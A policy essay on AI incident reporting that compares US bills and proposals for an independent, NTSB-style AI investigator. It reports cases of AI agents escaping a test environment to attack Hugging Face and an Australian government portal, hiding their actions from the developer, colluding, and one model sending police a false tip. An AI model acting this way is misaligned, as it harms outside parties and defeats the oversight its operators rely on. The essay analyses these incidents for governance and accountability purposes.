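Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing, which contains the broadest American definition of an incident. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator had set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

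### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting threshold

For the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. Nobody was hurt, so the attack could count as a critical safety incident only under the category for deception.

Arnold and Llerena, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, went through that category one element at a time:

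- **Deception.** The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means they had of solving the task.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit it.** This was arguably true, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased risk of catastrophe.** This was the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited financial damage is a long way from an event that kills dozens of people.

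They wrote this in July, before a report by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had taken steps to hide what they were doing. That finding made the deception easier to establish, but it didn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had increased enough to require reporting. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance think tank.

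The California test is somewhat circular. A government wants incident reports partly to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but the developer has to report only if one of these is already known to be true. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, points to advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or exposes a failure of safety or security. A short report takes a company little work, so the threshold for reporting can be much lower than for a full investigation.

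OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But as GovAI points out, EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The European Commission can investigate, but as the regulator, it would have little reason to ask whether its own supervision had been good enough.

The public therefore learned about these incidents when companies chose to disclose them. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own. In June, OpenAI's agents had also breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian prime minister said the company first told his government on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox (Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

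### From an algorithms board to the proposals of 2026

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. He wanted independent oversight at three stages: a review of major systems before anyone used them, continuous monitoring while they ran, and an investigation when they failed. If one board did both the reviews and the investigations, it would sometimes have to explain the failure of a system it had reviewed.

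The AI Incident Database, partly modelled on aviation's databases, has collected about 1,600 incidents since 2020. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, found no evidence that anyone with the power to ask a follow-up question had investigated any of them. The Cyber Safety Review Board began applying the NTSB's approach to digital incidents in 2022, but the government shut it down three years later.

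The Hugging Face attack revived the idea of independent investigation. In The Guardian in September 2026, Arnold and Llerena called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *Urgency Is Real* quotes the proposal at length. GovAI's brief came out on 18 September. Six days later, Johnson reported that Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, had introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), published later by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, urges the government to examine systemic failures as a step towards meaningful regulation.

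DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series* that members of both parties backed a bill in November to create a cyber and AI review board. Support from both parties gives it a better chance of passing than Markey's bill, though Congress has little time left for either this year.

| | Arnold and Llerena | GovAI | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
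| Trigger | Serious incidents that meet clear criteria in law | Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including in training, testing and internal use | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, plus near misses |
| Powers | Compel documents and testimony, and examine AI systems | The law would require an independent investigation | Subpoena witnesses |
| Host | A federal body, with priority over other agencies | Existing state and EU reporting systems | A five-member board that coordinates with the commerce secretary |
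| Secrecy and blame | Legal protection for some confidential information | A trial of legal protection for candid, early reports | No finding of legal fault |
| Publication | A public account of what happened | Lessons shared across the industry | Findings to help companies and the government |

Markey's trigger could have made it harder for the board to justify investigating the July attack. A company that hosts AI models is not a federal system and may not count as critical infrastructure, so the board might have had to rely on its authority over near misses or weaknesses in the AI supply chain. GovAI's trigger would have covered the attack more easily. It would also cover an escape that a developer stopped before it reached anyone else, which is a good reason to prefer it.

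Which department hosts Markey's board matters because the Commerce Department already houses CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, and several bills would have the department regulate developers as well. It would be harmless for the board only to share information with the commerce secretary, but if the secretary could influence which incidents it investigates, the head of a department that might be partly at fault would have a say in whether to investigate. The president would appoint the board's members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, but those terms may not protect them from dismissal. NTSB members have similar terms, and a court has now allowed the president to dismiss one at will.

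The proposals also differ in how much they would do to preserve evidence. Arnold and Llerena point to the airlines' duty to keep wreckage and records. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must keep. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill mainly about emergency shutdowns, would require developers to preserve data about a model's operation and the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The weights are especially important because investigators need them to test why an agent acted as it did, beyond reading the record of its actions.

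Secrecy and publication are conflicting goals. Hoefer notes that a candid report might identify which safeguard failed and when the engineers knew, which would help other developers but also anyone suing the company. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Warner, is meant to resolve this conflict for voluntary reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify the causes of each incident and could publish the incident in a database. It would have to anonymise those affected unless they consented, consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, and keep the submissions confidential.

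That is generous to companies that report, but NIST would identify causes only from what they chose to submit. The NTSB's arrangement would probably work better for a compulsory investigation, because it excludes the agency's conclusions from damages suits but does not exclude the company's own records.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. The act contains the core of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. It would require anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents. These would include unauthorised access to the model's weights, deception of the developer and loss of control, even if no one was harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets loss of control to include any escape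 from a test environment, in which case OpenAI would have had to report the attack.

But the bill would give the Commerce Department no power to demand documents or testimony about a report. The commentary describes this as a reporting desk with "no detectives". The bill would also displace the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois.

| Bill | Incident reports | Other main powers |
|---|---|---|
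| FRONTIER Act | To Commerce within 72 hours | Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | To Commerce within seven days | Commerce would tell Congress about the gravest threats within 48 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | To Homeland Security | Homeland Security could order emergency action |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Voluntary, to NIST | The National Security Agency would get access to frontier models 21 days before release |

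Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, covers safety incidents, dangerous capabilities, and security breaches, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with Representative Ted Lieu. Its triggers include attempts to evade a shutdown, ten or more deaths, and economic damage of at least $100 million, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from Lieu's office.

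None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and Congress has little record of passing such legislation. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected AI bills, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Senators from both parties were negotiating a separate safety bill in September (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). But this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

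### The argument for an AI investigator

The case for a body with powers like the NTSB's has four premises:

1. Serious AI incidents will keep happening, and they will leave something to learn from.
2. Outsiders can find causes that developers miss or withhold.
3. Somebody can act on what they find.
4. Voluntary access and the existing agencies are not enough.

If all four are true, governments should set up an independent investigator and give it legal powers.

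### Will there be incidents to learn from?

AI incidents have recurred. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by December 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had carried out hacks within a six-month period.

Some people think the alarm about these incidents is overdone. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, told a House hearing on 2 December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs. Chilson and METR have both said that companies deliberately lowered their safeguards for the tests. On this view, the agents did not go "rogue", and the developers should have taken more care. The known harm has also been modest compared with an air crash.

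Chilson is right that a test with the safeguards off is a poor guide to how a product behaves in ordinary use. But accident investigators mostly study human decisions. The Flight 1282 accident also resulted from human decisions, and the NTSB still had to work out why Boeing's training and the FAA's audits had let the mistake through. If careless testing caused the AI incidents, an investigator could usefully find out why several companies were careless in similar ways.

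More worryingly, the first AI catastrophe could be too large to learn from. Airlines became safer over decades in which each crash killed at most a few hundred people and the industry carried on. If a single AI failure could kill far more people or make recovery impossible, a thorough report afterwards would be of little use.

The best answer to this is to investigate near misses. OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the internet before they attacked Hugging Face, and if outsiders had promptly investigated the earlier escape, they might have prevented the attack. But investigating near misses helps only if the catastrophe resembles them. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that current models misbehave openly, and that training against the misbehaviour that developers detect may teach models to hide it. A model that behaved well until it could do great harm would give no warning. Governments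 therefore need assessors who test models beforehand, as well as investigators.

### Can outsiders find the causes?

The Hugging Face inquiry is good evidence that outside investigators can add to the understanding of an incident. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to get the best possible test result. After METR and Redwood's report, Arnold and Llerena could write that "the goal wasn't just to cheat, but to hide it", in an article that Common Dreams quotes.

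Finding out why a model did this is harder. An investigator can see that bolts are missing from an aircraft's door plug, but nobody can reliably identify a motive from a model's weights. Agents write out some of their reasoning, but this may leave out some of what influenced their actions. The cause may also lie in months of training, which OpenAI excluded from the inquiry.

AI investigators have one advantage over crash investigators if the developer has kept the model, because they can run it again hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, such as the scoring system or the instructions. If agents stop attacking outsiders when the test no longer penalises failure, the investigators have learned something about the cause without understanding every calculation in the model.

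Investigators could make many useful findings without explaining the model. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first account left open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly the company warned those affected. Investigators could answer all of these from emails, logs and interviews.

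The pace of AI development is a harder problem. Developers may replace a model several times before investigators finish a report as thorough as the NTSB's on Flight 1282. Vascik and colleagues had a similar doubt about drones. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed completely by then. The same concern applies to slow investigations.

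But causes such as weak monitoring and poorly isolated tests can persist through many changes of model, just as Boeing's instruction for removing parts caused trouble for at least ten years. An AI investigator would still need to work faster than the NTSB usually does, because a report that took two years and mostly explained the quirks of one obsolete model would be of little use. It would need to issue preliminary findings within weeks and urgent recommendations before the final report.

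### Who would act on the findings?

The NTSB can leave enforcement to the FAA, but the United States has no comparable regulator for AI. Critics raised a similar objection when President Biden proposed a "cyber NTSB" in 2021, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. They said that the NTSB works in a regulated industry, which cybersecurity is not, and that NTSB investigations took too long.

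The objection that an investigator without enforcement powers would be ineffective is weak in Europe, where the AI Office can already require developers to act. It is mostly right in the United States, where an investigator would depend on companies' willingness to change, on state regulators and on Congress. Microsoft acted on the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations without an order, but Yenkin-Majestic did not answer the Chemical Safety Board's letters. Frontier developers are more like Microsoft, since they are few, well known and worried about their reputations. That makes publication more effective, but it would be much harder to persuade them to follow a recommendation that would delay a valuable model by six months.

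Some people argue that binding rules should come first. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, told the December hearing that Congress "must place mandatory guardrails on frontier AI companies themselves". Plummer wanted compulsory pre-release tests for dangerous hacking abilities, reports of serious incidents to regulators, and access for independent evaluators. If Congress can pass only one AI law, binding rules would be a reasonable choice, because they can prevent some incidents, while an investigator can only explain them.

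Investigations could also begin before Congress agrees on detailed rules, and there is a case for this order because legislators do not yet know which safeguards work. Toh treats investigation as preparation for regulation, and the NTSB's early work on crashes into terrain helped prepare the FAA's rule on warning equipment. The political danger is that opponents of regulation could support an investigator and then argue that Congress should wait for its reports.

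### Could existing agencies do the work?

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general took an interest. White also reported, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, that Republicans at the December hearing thought agencies should use existing laws. Burlison mentioned laws against fraud, theft and computer hacking. Chilson suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against companies that misled their customers.

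These agencies can punish some misconduct, but none is well suited to explaining an incident. Johnson points out that the main federal hacking law requires specific intent to get into a computer without authorisation. In many of these cases, no human asked the agent to break in. The FTC would ask whether a company had deceived people, which could leave out most of the technical causes. Arnold and Llerena argue that no agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

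Congress can compel evidence itself, and House Democrats have promised investigations starting in January 2027. A committee with subpoena power could start much sooner than a new agency; the Chemical Safety Board waited seven years for its first budget. But committees have few technical staff, and each party tends to ask the questions that suit it. CAISI has staff who understand frontier models, but it cannot compel evidence and might have to investigate a model it had tested.

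Voluntary access is better than nothing, and Wijk and colleagues got a lot from OpenAI by asking. But companies have less reason to agree the more they have to hide. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, made this argument to Congress about cyber investigations. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he thought subpoenas would be useful in large, complex cases where companies had profits to protect, though another witness disagreed. Herr's description fits frontier AI developers well.

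### July 2026 with an investigator

Suppose Congress had already given an AI investigator the NTSB's powers, with a trigger that covered the attack on Hugging Face. Airlines must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately, so under a similar rule OpenAI would have had to notify the investigator as soon as it learned what its agents had done. Even if OpenAI had said nothing, the investigator could have opened a case based on Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. It could then have examined Hugging Face's logs and, if necessary, demanded that developers check whether the agents were theirs. It might have identified OpenAI before the company came forward on 21 July.

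The legal duty to preserve evidence would have mattered most in those first days. If the investigator had held an earlier copy of the agents' message board, there would have been less doubt about tampering. The duty would also have required OpenAI to keep the main model behind the attack available for testing.

The investigator could have insisted on running that model in a properly isolated environment. As under the party system, OpenAI's engineers could have set up the tests on the company's own computers while the investigator chose the experiments and watched the results. This would have avoided the serious risk of theft that comes with taking the weights away. The researchers might then have been able to tell whether the design of the test had caused the attack or only made it more likely.

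The investigator could also have chosen its own questions and the period to examine, starting with the collusion in May. It could have asked the staff who cleaned up after the earlier escape who had decided that testing could continue, and what they thought had changed. It could have examined the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems too.

If prosecutors had opened a criminal inquiry after Hugging Face's complaint, some of those employees might have refused to answer questions, as the pipeline workers did after the Bellingham fire.

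With its own analysts, the investigator would not have had to rely on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, though it would probably have needed some AI system to process them all. OpenAI could have objected to what the report disclosed, but it could not have removed anything that a key finding depended on.

The investigator could also have looked beyond Hugging Face by issuing an urgent recommendation in July that every frontier developer search its logs for similar escapes, which might have revealed the Australian breach sooner. Hoefer describes another case, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and the company detected it only in late September. Regular log searches might have caught it earlier.

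An independent investigator would not necessarily have been quicker. METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI by the end of July because the company let them in, whereas a dispute over a subpoena could have taken months. The investigator also could not have ordered OpenAI to keep the agents switched off or made other developers disconnect their tests from the internet. Only a regulator could have done that, and in July 2026 no American agency had clear authority to do it.
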